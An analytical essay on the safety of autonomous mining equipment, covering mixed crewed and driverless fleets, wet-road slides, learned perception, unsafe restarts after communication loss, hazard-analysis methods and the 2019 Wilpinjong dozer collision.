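Isolation also greatly restricts access. When the Australian mine Northparkes prepared to automate its loaders, it found that people would be unable to enter or pass through the sections where the machines were running. That affected many other jobs in the mine, and Northparkes succeeded with the technology only on its third attempt.

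This would be much harder at a surface mine. The water cart has to wet the roads that the trucks use, the grader has to smooth them, and the bulldozer has to clear rock from beside the excavator while trucks come and go. Stopping the trucks for each of these jobs would sacrifice much of the benefit of machines that don't take breaks.

One way round this is to take people out of the other machines too. Suppliers are automating water carts and light vehicles as well as trucks. Cooper reports in *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, an August 2026 magazine feature, that the most popular product of the Chinese supplier CiDi combines driverless trucks with remotely operated excavators. This takes both the truck drivers and the excavator operators out of the pit. If mines also take the operators out of bulldozers and graders, surface haulage could become almost as isolated from people as underground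 loading already is.

### Crewed and driverless trucks on the same roads

Earlier mines generally kept crewed haul trucks apart from driverless ones, although graders and water carts worked among both. Many newer mines instead run mixed fleets, in which crewed and driverless haul trucks work together, so more drivers work among the driverless trucks.

The reasons for mixing crewed and driverless trucks are mostly practical. One mine that needed to convert 82 trucks wanted to introduce the driverless ones as quickly as it could, and its haulage circuit was too complex to split between two fleets. Its control system treats the crewed trucks as if they were driverless, whereas the system Hamada and Saito described reserves no road for crewed vehicles. A crewed haul truck has an assigned destination, so its route is easier to predict than a grader's. But treating it as driverless presumably protects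 other trucks only if the driver goes where the system expects.

A new Australian coal mine partly separates its driverless trucks from its crewed ones. The driverless trucks haul the overburden (the rock above the coal), and the crewed trucks haul the coal. Each fleet has its own excavators and tipping points, but both use the same main haul roads. People at the mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the greatest challenge had been the amount of training, because everyone on site had to learn to work safely around the driverless trucks.

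Incompatible software can keep a fleet mixed for longer. Krishnan reported in 2026 that Komatsu's FrontRunner controls the Komatsu trucks at the Salobo mine in Brazil, while people still drive the Caterpillar trucks because those are not configured for it. Volvo promotes its Autona/earth system as designed to run driverless and conventional vehicles in the same operating area, so that a mine doesn't have to replace its whole fleet at once, according to Skillings.

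The largest mixed fleet with published numbers is at an open-pit coal mine in north-west China. According to Cooper, CiDi says it had 56 driverless trucks working there among roughly 500 crewed vehicles in 2024. That is about nine crewed vehicles for each driverless truck, compared with about three at the mine that had the same number of driverless trucks in 2017. CiDi's figures show that such a fleet can operate, but not how safely, because they don't include counts of encroachments or collisions.

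*Safety Assessment for the Implementation of Autonomous Haulage Systems* simulated an open-pit mine to compare crewed, mixed and fully driverless fleets. Collisions fell as the number of driverless vehicles rose, though some busy intersections were still high-risk. This suggests that a mixed fleet is safer than a fully crewed one but less safe than a fully driverless one. That seems plausible, but a simulated collision rate depends heavily on how the model represents drivers' mistakes. For example, a model that left out drivers who trust the truck to stop could make a mixed fleet look safer than it is. Incident records from mines partway through the changeover would be much stronger evidence, if they included driving hours.

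Guidance for mixed traffic is still developing. In *Safety Requirements for Mixed-Traffic Operation of Autonomous Haulage Systems in Surface Mining*, Ede, Pekarski and colleagues propose a safety concept for such traffic and argue that the industry needs clear standards for bringing autonomous machines into working mines. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025) covers collisions between autonomous and crewed equipment. The controls the regulator expects include proximity detection and collision avoidance, autonomous systems fit for their purpose, and effective isolation.

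Mixed fleets make separation depend even more on the map and on people, and the trucks cannot ensure that either is reliable. The map must match the ground, including every junction, earth bank and boundary that has changed since the last survey. People must carry working equipment, lock the areas they enter and give way when the rules require it. The truck's obstacle sensors are a backup for when the map is wrong or people don't meet these requirements, and in 2014 they detected the water cart too late.

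A mine can insist on both because it controls who enters and can retrain or remove drivers who ignore the rules. A warehouse closed to the public could impose similar conditions on its staff, but a shop or a family home could not, since customers and children don't carry beacons and nobody resurveys a room each time the furniture moves. A robot in a shop or home would have to rely mainly on its own sensors, which in a mine are the last layer of protection.

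## Wet roads, unidentified objects and the move to learned perception

Obstacle sensors can prevent a collision only if the truck has enough grip to stop. On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain at Jimblebar, an empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded truck at 27 km/h when they collided, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Nobody was hurt.

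BHP told the state regulator that it had not slowed the trucks because the storm arrived so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to have adequate controls in place while the investigation continued. Mining Technology pointed out that Western Australia's 2015 code had no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather. The industry group OpenAutonomy says the collision led to a review of wet-weather procedures. It also says both trucks lost traction, whereas the regulator mentioned a loss of traction only for the empty one.

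The regulator's summaries describe two other similar incidents. In February 2020, after rain, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp. In May 2018, a truck going down a waste ramp slid, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. The regulator said it rolled because it had moved from wet ground to dry as it slid. Presumably the tyres gripped again while the truck was sideways, and its momentum tipped it over.

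### Sliding while working as designed

The most detailed summary describes an empty truck whose rear wheels lost grip in July 2017 as it went down a curved, seven-degree ramp at 47 km/h. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h without leaving its lane. Then it crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered much harder braking, and slid left until it stopped against an earth bank. The event took nine seconds, four of them after the hard braking began. Early findings suggested that someone had put too much water on the ramp. According to the summary, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, engineers analysed the truck's data and found that the truck had "operated as designed".

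That finding is reasonable, because the truck braked when it left its lane, as its designers intended. But they had given it no way to detect a wet road. Traction control helps only once the wheels have started to slip. To prevent the slip, someone has to notice the water and mark the stretch as a slower zone in the software. Drivers used to adjust their own speed and, according to Pascoe and colleagues, warn one another about bad stretches of road.

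Hard braking can make a slide worse, because a skidding tyre has little grip left for steering. In February 2016 a truck approaching an excavator on a freshly watered road slid out of its lane, then returned and stayed in it for about 45 metres. When it left the lane again, the system triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid another 20 metres and ended up about 4 metres outside its lane. A haul truck's safe state is standing still, but on a slippery road the truck may cross someone else's path before it stops.

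At Jimblebar, loss of traction on wet or slippery roads accounted for 116 of the 432 driverless-truck incidents, or 27%, more than any other hazard. Road conditions accounted for only 32 of the 566 crewed-truck incidents, even though that category also included rough roads. Based on the hours implied by the study's average rates, driverless trucks had roughly 230 of these incidents per million hours and crewed trucks had roughly 55.

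That comparison is rough, and the true difference is probably smaller because driverless trucks record more of their slides. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks are more likely to lose traction, but they think an alert, experienced driver might well notice a wet road and slow down in time. That seems right to me for rain, but less so for a ramp around the next bend that a water cart has just soaked.

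### How far a truck needs to stop

A vehicle on a level road needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance travelled before braking starts, and the second is the distance travelled while braking.

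At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a truck with a one-second delay travels 11 metres before it begins to slow. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, it needs another 13 metres to stop, for a total of about 24. On a more slippery road with a coefficient of 0.2, braking takes 31 metres and the total is about 43. To stop within 24 metres on that road, the truck would have to travel at about 28 km/h.

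The difference is much larger on a downhill ramp, because gravity pulls the truck forward while it brakes. For a downhill slope at angle θ, (μ cos θ − sin θ) replaces μ in the formula. This table compares a level road with a seven-degree descent like the one in the July 2017 incident, for a truck travelling at 40 km/h with a one-second delay.

| Road | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 24 m | 43 m |
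| Seven-degree descent | 28 m | 93 m |

If friction on that descent fell below about 0.12, the brakes could not stop the truck. These friction values are illustrative, not measured at a mine. The formula also assumes the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip. A heavily loaded truck with weaker brakes would need more room to stop, especially on a dry road.

Setting a slower speed zone is therefore an effective control, but only if somebody sets it before the trucks reach the wet stretch and the trucks slow down gradually as they approach it. Pascoe and colleagues attribute six of Jimblebar's incidents to speed zones that made trucks brake sharply, a problem that wet roads made worse. A controller who added a slow zone just ahead of a moving truck could have caused it to slide.

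### Braking for tumbleweed

Jimblebar's detectors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so trucks also braked hard for harmless objects and sometimes slid out of their lanes. Pascoe and colleagues list an obstacle on the road, such as a rock or an earth bank, as the hazard in 47 of the driverless incidents. The mine therefore focused on clearing such objects. People also had to give trucks permission to continue past obstacles that were safe to pass.

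A false alarm on a dry road mostly just delays a truck, but on a wet road it can make a truck weighing hundreds of tonnes slide into the next lane. Better object recognition could therefore make the trucks safer as well as more productive, provided they still stop for everything they should.

The detectors also missed obstacles. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that object detection was not effective in reverse and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them. This is a serious gap because haul trucks routinely reverse up to tipping points and excavators, where bulldozers are working.

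Driverless drill rigs have had similar failures. In October 2018 a rig moving to a new drilling pattern hit a parked light vehicle, and the mine stopped the rest of its autonomous fleet while it tested the hazard-detection systems. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the regulator's summaries of such collisions typically don't explain why obstacle avoidance failed. For example, the sensor's view might have been blocked, or the software might have discarded a correct reading, and those faults would need different fixes.

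### Cameras and neural networks

Newer suppliers are trying to solve the tumbleweed problem with software that identifies an object before the truck responds. The usual method is to train a neural network on many labelled images. Given a new image, the network produces a score for each category, such as person, tyre or debris. Other software uses these scores, along with the object's position and movement, to determine whether the truck should stop, slow down or carry on.

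Pronto, the San Francisco company that sells retrofit kits, began with only cameras. Pronto's chief technology officer, Cat Culkin, said in International Mining's *Pronto on next level fleet autonomy* (2022) that neural networks were very good at telling whether something in the truck's way was debris, a tyre or a person. If an animal wandered onto the road and off again, the truck would slow down without stopping. The company described its system as "really good at stopping for things that need to be stopped for" and at ignoring the rest.

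Pronto also said that its cameras could assess which parts of a muddy, wet road were drivable, and that its software could choose a safe speed for the conditions. If this works reliably, it addresses both weaknesses seen at Jimblebar. I would want to see test results before relying on it, because a camera records only how a road looks, and two wet surfaces that look much the same can have very different friction. Pronto could test this fairly simply by comparing the software's chosen speeds with measured stopping distances on wet ramps.

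The networks may do more than label objects. According to Mining Magazine's *Pronto speed autonomy's adoption*, they analyse the images together with other inputs to make driving decisions. That description leaves open whether a network sets the steering and speed directly or passes its results to rules that engineers wrote. A certifier would need to know which, because such rules can limit the effect of a mistaken label.

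Pronto has since added lidar and radar in new versions for larger trucks, while still selling the camera-only version for quarries. In February 2026 it said that a 400-ton truck needs to detect obstacles from further away than cameras alone allow, and that dense fog, dust and snow can frequently halt camera-only systems. In 2022 the company had described cameras as very robust in dust and slightly better than the human eye in fog and snow. Both descriptions could be true, since a driver may also have to stop in thick fog, but the later one is more useful to a mine deciding when its trucks can run.

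Other suppliers combine sensors too. Applied Intuition's *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks ‘See’?* (2026) describes a system using lidar, cameras and radar on sites with no lane lines or kerbs. Komatsu has turned to Pronto for smaller trucks. It is fitting Pronto's system to a growing number of quarry trucks at its Arizona test site and at customers' sites, according to SAE International's *AUTONOMOUS QUARRY HAULAGE in high demand* (2025).

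### What the newer suppliers have published

Pronto's best-documented operation is a Texas quarry belonging to Heidelberg Materials, where its camera-only system hauled more than two million tons in less than eight months, or about 29,000 trips assuming 70 tons a load. This is good evidence that the system can do useful work, but much weaker evidence about the classifier, because the announcement doesn't include how often a person or an unexpected vehicle was in a truck's way, or how often trucks stopped unnecessarily. If people almost never walked on the haul road, the system could have hauled that much without testing the most important decision.

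EACON, whose trucks are mostly in China, develops its own driving software and core control parts, while truck makers build vehicles to its specifications, according to *概要*, the summary of its draft listing document. OpenAutonomy's *EACON Mining Technology* describes the company's ORCASTRA system as having 360-degree perception. This could improve on older trucks' poor rear detection, but the system may not recognize objects equally well in every direction. It is also unclear how much of its object recognition is learned.

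In January 2026, EACON said it had completed "comprehensive system-level validation" of perception, planning, decision-making and vehicle control at a Western Australian gold operation, according to International Mining's *EACON confirms autonomy milestone reached at Norton Gold Fields Mulgarrie* (2026). The validation cleared the system for more testing on site but was not a final approval. Six retrofitted Komatsu trucks have since worked day and night shifts at the nearby Havana Pit. Krishnan writes that the safety case for night work must cover reduced visibility, encounters with crewed vehicles and changing road conditions. Other mines would learn far more from a public version of that safety case, with test results for each of these, than from EACON's statement.

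CiDi's system uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The company also has perception equipment that combines several kinds of sensor, and it is developing a "world model" for mines, according to Yicai Global's *UK's MMD Allies With CiDi to Bring Chinese Firm's Autonomous Haulage System*. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, such as where a bulldozer is likely to move next.

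CiDi's *Application Proof*, a draft of its stock-exchange listing document, reports only one independently certified test. In 2022 China's National Institute of Metrology certified that CiDi's driverless trucks had reached 104% of the efficiency of crewed ones. The test compared nine trucks of each kind, all working 16 hours a day under otherwise identical conditions. This design suited a comparison of output, but it did not measure whether the trucks recognised people.

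The company's safety claims are harder to interpret. Mining Technology's *CiDi China*, a supplier profile, credits the company's trucks with 550 days of accident-free operation at a cement company's mine. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from that without the number of trucks, their driving hours and a definition of an accident. By February 2026 CiDi's trucks had driven more than 30 million kilometres autonomously, according to OpenAutonomy. That figure would be a good basis for a rate if the company also published the number of collisions and near misses over the same distance.

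CiDi also says that one operator can monitor around 100 trucks (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads*). Komatsu's figure is up to 30. An operator watching 100 trucks has less time to check each obstacle or wet ramp, so more depends on the software judging them correctly without help.

None of the three companies appears to have published how often its system fails to recognise a person at different distances and in different light and weather. They also don't seem to have published incident rates with driving hours. The established manufacturers are not much more open, since the Jimblebar figures came from a mine's own database. EACON's Australian trucks may eventually produce better public evidence, because Western Australian mines have to report certain incidents to the regulator.

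### When software may decide not to brake

An older truck brakes for almost any solid object it detects in its path. Its main way of hitting a person is therefore to miss them altogether. A truck with a classifier can also detect a person, mistake them for something harmless and keep going. If m is the chance that the sensors miss a person and c is the chance that the classifier dismisses a person they have detected, the chance of not braking is

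m + (1 − m)c

Suppose the sensors miss one person in 10,000 and the classifier wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the rest as safe to ignore. The truck would then fail to brake for about 11 people in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the classifier. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good sensors can't make up for the errors of a classifier that can override them.

A classifier could also make the truck safer. Engineers sometimes make a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms. If a classifier filters out those alarms, they can raise the sensitivity again so that the detector misses fewer people. The truck would also brake hard less often on wet roads. To tell which effect is larger, a certifier has to measure both false alarms and missed people on the same version of the software, preferably the one the mine will run.

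A camera captures many images each second, but this helps less than one might expect because mistakes in successive images are not independent. Someone crouching beside a tyre may look like part of the tyre in every image, and the classifier could repeat the mistake until the truck reaches them. Test results should therefore count whole encounters instead of individual images. Otherwise, a few long failures will be easy to miss among thousands of correct labels.

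The classifier also has to recognise the person while the truck still has room to stop. Recognition at 30 metres is early enough for a truck that needs 24 metres to stop, but too late for one that needs 43. Rain can reduce a camera's range and lengthen the stopping distance, so good results on a dry day don't show that the truck is safe in a storm. If the software also chooses the speed from the appearance of the road, the certifier has to test recognition and speed choice together, because a truck that overestimated the grip would drive too fast to stop within the distance at which it can recognise someone.

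Engineers could limit the risk by restricting what the classifier may ignore. They could let it dismiss dust, for instance, while a separate written rule stopped the truck for any large solid object that lidar or radar detected, however the classifier labeled it. An inspector could read and test that rule. The truck would still stop for large tumbleweeds, so the mine would lose some of the benefit. Pronto's versions with lidar and radar have the sensors for such a rule, but Pronto didn't specify in its announcement what the truck does when the sensors disagree.

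Crewed vehicles entering Pronto's autonomous zones carry a transponder, so the autonomous trucks don't depend on cameras alone to find them. The classifier therefore matters most for people on foot and for vehicles without a working transponder.

Software updates also make approval harder. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that mines already put considerable effort into testing updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. If the software used written rules, a manufacturer could at least list the lines it had edited. Retraining a network can change many of its internal numbers at once, and a version that is better at recognising tumbleweed might be worse at recognising a person in a dusty jacket. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite Cummings's warning that systems using machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new engineering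 processes. At a minimum, the supplier should repeat the tests with people, in wet and dry conditions, each time it retrains the network.

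## Trucks that moved again after communications failed

Perception and braking protect people while a truck is moving. In four Australian incidents between 2018 and 2023, driverless trucks had stopped safely but became dangerous when they moved again. At least two of the incidents, and probably a third, began with a loss of communications, which normally makes a driverless truck stop.

### Christmas Creek, February 2019

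On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia reversed slowly into a parked driverless truck. Its back corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, which took the detail from The West Australian newspaper. Nobody was hurt.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote the newspaper's account of the cause. The truck was reversing when the Wi-Fi dropped out, and it stopped. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed anyway.

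If that account is right, the stop and the lidar both worked, and it is unclear why the truck moved with an obstacle in view. Someone may have overridden the stop, as technicians did at Jimblebar's waste dumps. Or the truck may have been recovering from exception mode. Mining staff at a workshop described in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, said that a recovering truck usually travels some distance before it recognises obstacles again. Both explanations are only guesses about what happened at Christmas Creek.

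Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). The company made that statement four days after the collision, before it had finished investigating. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree and think there was clearly some kind of error involving communications between the truck and the control room. Gaines may have meant only that no equipment had broken.

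The state regulator began its own inquiry and planned to review Fortescue's report before deciding on further action. Its public summary is a single sentence recording that one truck reversed into another, so other mines can learn very little from it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the result could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

### The boarding near miss of December 2019

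The regulator published much more about a near miss on 29 December 2019, when two trucks drove off as workers were boarding them. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) reconstructs the events. (DMIRS, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, succeeded the Department of Mines and Petroleum.)

The incident began when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. When a crewed vehicle stops reporting its position, the control system puts a "safety bubble" around it that driverless trucks have to stay out of. The bubbles stopped two trucks that were still in contact with the system, but staff assumed these trucks had lost contact too.

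| What happened | Actual state of the two trucks | What staff believed |
|---|---|---|
| The trailer failed and crewed vehicles nearby lost contact | Exception mode, in contact, waiting for the bubbles to clear | The trucks had lost contact and could not restart |
| Two operators went to drive the trucks away manually | Exception mode | The trucks were safe to board |
| Staff began deactivating the vehicles in the area | Exception mode, as long as a bubble remained | Deactivating a vehicle would not affect the trucks |
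| Staff deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact | Autonomous mode, following the last command | The trucks still could not restart |

Each truck sounded its horn twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Nobody had sent the trucks a new command to start. Exception mode ends as soon as its cause clears, and the earlier command to drive was still in force. In suspended mode, the trucks would have waited for a person to release them, whatever happened to the bubbles. A parked truck looks much the same in either mode except for its indicator lights, which the operators did not check.

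DMIRS gives three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not identify the exception mode, and deactivating the light vehicles allowed the trucks to resume moving. It also lists contributory causes, including confusion about the modes, too little backup in the network, and trucks that did not detect a person about to board. Staff could also override functions designed as critical safety controls, and earlier communication problems may have made staff less alert to the danger.

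Most of the actions DMIRS required concern procedures and training. Mines had to review how people board trucks, assess the risks of manual overrides and make safe states recognisable in the field. They also had to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, or having them follow another vehicle. Either method would protect people better than another boarding procedure because nobody would have to approach the truck. But remote control needs a working radio link, which the mine may have just lost.

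### Goonyella, August 2023

At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a loss of communications stopped the driverless trucks around an excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and a Caterpillar truck already in position for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm, but the operator was unhurt.

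The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) includes the case in its review of August 2023 without naming the mine. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identifies it as Goonyella, a BHP Mitsubishi Alliance mine, and includes no statement from the company. The magazine remarked that an excavator is usually the largest machine in the pit and can take care of itself, but the excavator's size does little to protect an operator who is outside the cab.

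Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. He said the mine was responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union, called the incident "a failure in safety systems" that had exposed a worker to serious harm. The two statements are compatible, because the machines can all meet their specifications even when the arrangements for restarting them are unsafe.

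Hill wanted Queensland's coal-mine safety law updated, with clear guidelines for people who start machines remotely. He also said no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. The inspectorate did not go that far, but it asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, whether someone must first speak to every operator on the circuit, and what the rules are for leaving a machine during an outage. It also suggested that excavators could detect when their operator is not in the seat.

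An empty-seat detector that kept nearby trucks stopped would probably have prevented the Goonyella collision without relying on anyone to remember a radio call, but it would not protect a surveyor or mechanic on foot. A warning horn helps anyone who can hear it, as it did in December 2019, but only if the truck then waits long enough for them to get clear.

### A manual restart

A restart can be unsafe even with a person at the wheel. In the October 2018 collision on a ramp, a worker drove a restarted truck, which was not yet broadcasting its position, into another truck's path.

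Suspended mode would not have helped, because the worker started the truck deliberately. Even a short delay in broadcasting matters, since a truck moving at 10 km/h covers almost three metres every second. A light in the cab could have shown the worker when the broadcast had begun. An interlock that kept the brakes on until then would have been better, because it would not depend on the worker noticing a light.

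### Stopping and restarting as separate safety functions

These incidents are a good reason to treat stopping a truck and keeping it stopped as two separate safety functions. A truck should stop if any one of several problems occurs, such as a lost signal or an obstacle ahead. It should start again only if all the problems have cleared and nobody is close enough to be hurt. The control system can check whether the problems on its list have cleared, but a person on foot carries no beacon and may not be on that list. Exception mode then treats missing information about people as evidence that nobody is there.

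Braking takes seconds, but the truck may then have to stay still for an hour while people repair the network. The longer it stands, the more likely someone is to climb down from a machine or walk up to the truck, as happened at Goonyella. A remote-stop button can halt the truck, but a different safeguard has to keep it from moving again too soon.

Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous. In early 2025 an empty driverless truck in Canada was leaving a dump at 54 km/h when an emergency stop took it out of its lane, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). At Jimblebar, trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network, and they often left their lanes too. A more reliable network therefore prevents some sudden stops as well as the restarts that follow them.

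A learned robot would also need protection against restarting. Someone may reach into its workspace to free a jammed object while it is paused, and its next movement may be harder to predict than a truck's. A switch outside the neural network could keep the robot stopped until a person released it, and an inspector could test that switch without understanding the network. Stopping is not safe for every robot, however, because some fall over when switched off.

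### Why a list of component failures misses the restart

Engineers often look for hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of a machine, they list the possible failures, with the effect and likelihood of each, and then add safeguards. Brosque and Halder (2024) of SafeAI, which fits driverless systems to existing trucks, give an example in *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*. Their safety requirement is that a truck must detect when its computer loses power and "stop immediately". This is sensible, but it doesn't cover what the truck should do when the power comes back.

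Other methods combine the probabilities of separate failures. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million uses. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts are independent, behave the same together as alone, and don't affect one another through feedback. People and software often break these assumptions. In December 2019 the staff deactivated the vehicles because they misunderstood why the trucks were standing still, so their action was not an independent random failure.

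One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines at touchdown. Its leg sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft was destroyed even though each part did what its designers had specified.

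Haight and Burgess-Limerick similarly say that all systems functioned as designed during the boarding near miss. This is slightly too strong, because the communications trailer had failed. An analysis of component failures could have identified the trailer as a weak point and recommended a second one, which might well have prevented the incident. But the restart hazard would have remained whenever a truck stopped in exception mode and somebody walked up to it.

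### Finding the hazard through control actions

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start from the commands that people and software give, and ask when each could be dangerous. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about.

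For the boarding near miss, the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is a truck moving while someone is beside it or climbing aboard. The diagram would show the control room, field operators, control software and trucks, with arrows for commands going one way and feedback, such as the indicator lights, coming back.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Someone may fail to give a necessary command, give a dangerous one, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. The following list applies these categories to the events of December 2019.

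| Control action | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Suspend the truck | Nobody gives the command before an operator approaches |
| Deactivate a crewed vehicle | Staff do it while that vehicle's bubble is holding a truck that someone is boarding |
| Hold the truck in exception mode | The hold ends before the operator has taken control |
| Resume driving | The software allows it while a person is beside the truck |

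The last step is to ask why staff or software would give these commands. One of Thomas's prompts is to explain why a controller "incorrectly believes X". Staff could believe that a truck had lost contact when it was really waiting for a bubble to clear, because a truck stands still in both cases. The software could allow a truck to move because it had no information about people on foot.

The answers suggest specific design changes. The system could automatically suspend a truck when someone is sent to recover it. The deactivation screen could list every truck that would start moving and block the command until a person had confirmed that each one was clear. The analysts don't need to predict that a trailer will fail to propose these changes, because a truck in exception mode is dangerous to board whatever stopped it.

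Hazards are easy to find after reading the incident report, so a trial on a hypothetical mine is better evidence. Hassall and colleagues tried four methods with nine people from the industry in a one-day workshop on driverless haulage in May 2021. In the STPA exercise, the group marked failure to pause or suspend a truck before approaching it as a high priority, because someone could be run over. They listed misunderstanding the mode lights as a possible cause, and noted that people could approach a faulted truck without suspending it, after talking to the controller and checking the lights. In December 2019, the staff thought their trucks had faulted, and the operators did not check the lights.

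The same group used a version of FMEA to analyze restarting a truck after an exception. They expected lost production in most cases, and contact with an earth bank or other obstacle if someone started the wrong truck, but did not mention a person being hit in that entry. This supports the case for STPA, although the group had little time and did not finish every part of either analysis.

The participants also found the hazard with a simpler method, a general discussion of what could go wrong. They listed a truck moving off as a person approached, with failure to suspend the truck among the causes. They may have known about the December 2019 case, since DMIRS had released its report the day before the workshop. Participants in the study said this method relies on past experience, which makes it less useful for a new kind of machine with no incident history.

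Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. In their mining study, *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining*, however, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that no method was significantly more effective than the others and suggested combining them. Their conclusion rests largely on participants' opinions, so it does not settle which method finds more hazards.

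STPA can also miss a restart if nobody lists it as a control action. Brosque and Halder used the method on a driverless haul truck at SafeAI's test site in California. Their worked example covers a truck that fails to stop for an obstacle, stops too late or applies the wrong brake, and leads to a requirement to stay at least 20 metres away. It does not cover the command to set off again.

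## The Wilpinjong dozer collision and the limits of remote supervision

A remote supervisor can stop a machine before it hurts someone only if they notice the danger in time. On 27 May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a trainee in a control trailer was supervising three driverless bulldozers. One of them reversed into a crewed excavator while the trainee was dealing with a fault on another. The main account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

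### A rule and a bank of rock

The dozers were pushing overburden across the pit in parallel strips called slots. Peabody Energy, the mine's owner, began with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 and had four by 2018. One of the four was out for maintenance on the day of the collision. For each slot, the supervisor made the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeated it alone up to 12 times before the supervisor had to reconnect.

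Before each push, the dozers reversed towards the highwall, the steep rock face behind the slots. An excavator had to clear the loose rock there, normally in one half of the area while the dozers worked in the other. It piled the rock into a long bank along the back of the slots.

A site procedure barred crewed machines from any slot where a dozer was working, and the bank marked where the slots began. Neither of the mine's two geofences could enforce this rule. The outer one raised an alarm when an equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that began to leave. The excavator crossed neither boundary during the shift because it was working inside both.

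The control system couldn't locate the excavator either. The mine had not fitted it with the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other system it carried. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that no collision avoidance was operating at the time.

### Fourteen seconds

When the shift began, the excavator's operator saw a bank behind slot 16. He later left to do another job and took a meal break. Afterwards he discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and an experienced trainer, but nobody mentioned where each dozer was. He thought all the dozers had moved to the southern end during his break, but one was still in slot 16.

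He started again at 1.30 pm, working south along the highwall and facing away from the slots. Piled-up dirt hid the dozers from him. The bank now ended just before slot 16, and at about 1.40 he continued past its end.

The trainee had been watching one of the other two dozers, about 50 metres away, and then switched to the third when it stopped pushing. The main screen showed four camera views from whichever dozer the trainee selected, and the others appeared only as small pictures in a side panel. The trainer was also in the trailer but did not prevent the collision.

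The dozer was reversing at about 7 km/h, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary account, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). It pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the highwall, then hit it several more times as the dozer kept driving toward its programmed coordinates. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact because its software treated five seconds of track slip as a fault.

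That check worked only because the excavator was heavy and had a rock wall behind it. The dozer would probably have pushed a pickup along without its tracks slipping.

The excavator operator could stop the dozer only by radioing the trailer. His first call failed because of the channel selection and other radio traffic, and the dozer had already stopped by the time he got through. He was not injured, but the collision damaged his ladder and he needed help to climb down.

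### What the mine changed

The regulator found no material breach of safety law. It investigated with the mine and workers' representatives, starting from an analysis the mine had commissioned from an independent facilitator. The published findings include the mine's own decisions as well as the operators' mistakes, even though a company has reasons to play down its own faults in such an analysis.

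Inspections had missed the gap in the bank. The bank was an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often. The mine had also trained workers inconsistently in the latest procedures. When it assessed the risks of running several dozers, it had not considered whether more machines and more movement called for extra protection.

The same assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but the mine decided that it was not "reasonably practicable", the test in Australian safety law. The mine installed a version of it after the collision, which makes the original decision look weak, though it doesn't prove the technology was practicable at the time of the assessment. The NSW Resources Regulator advised mines considering an extra safeguard to ask "why not?" instead of why they should add it.

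| Problem on the day | The mine's change |
|---|---|
| The control system could not locate the excavator | Satellite positioning on the excavator, with an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and an automatic stop at 20 |
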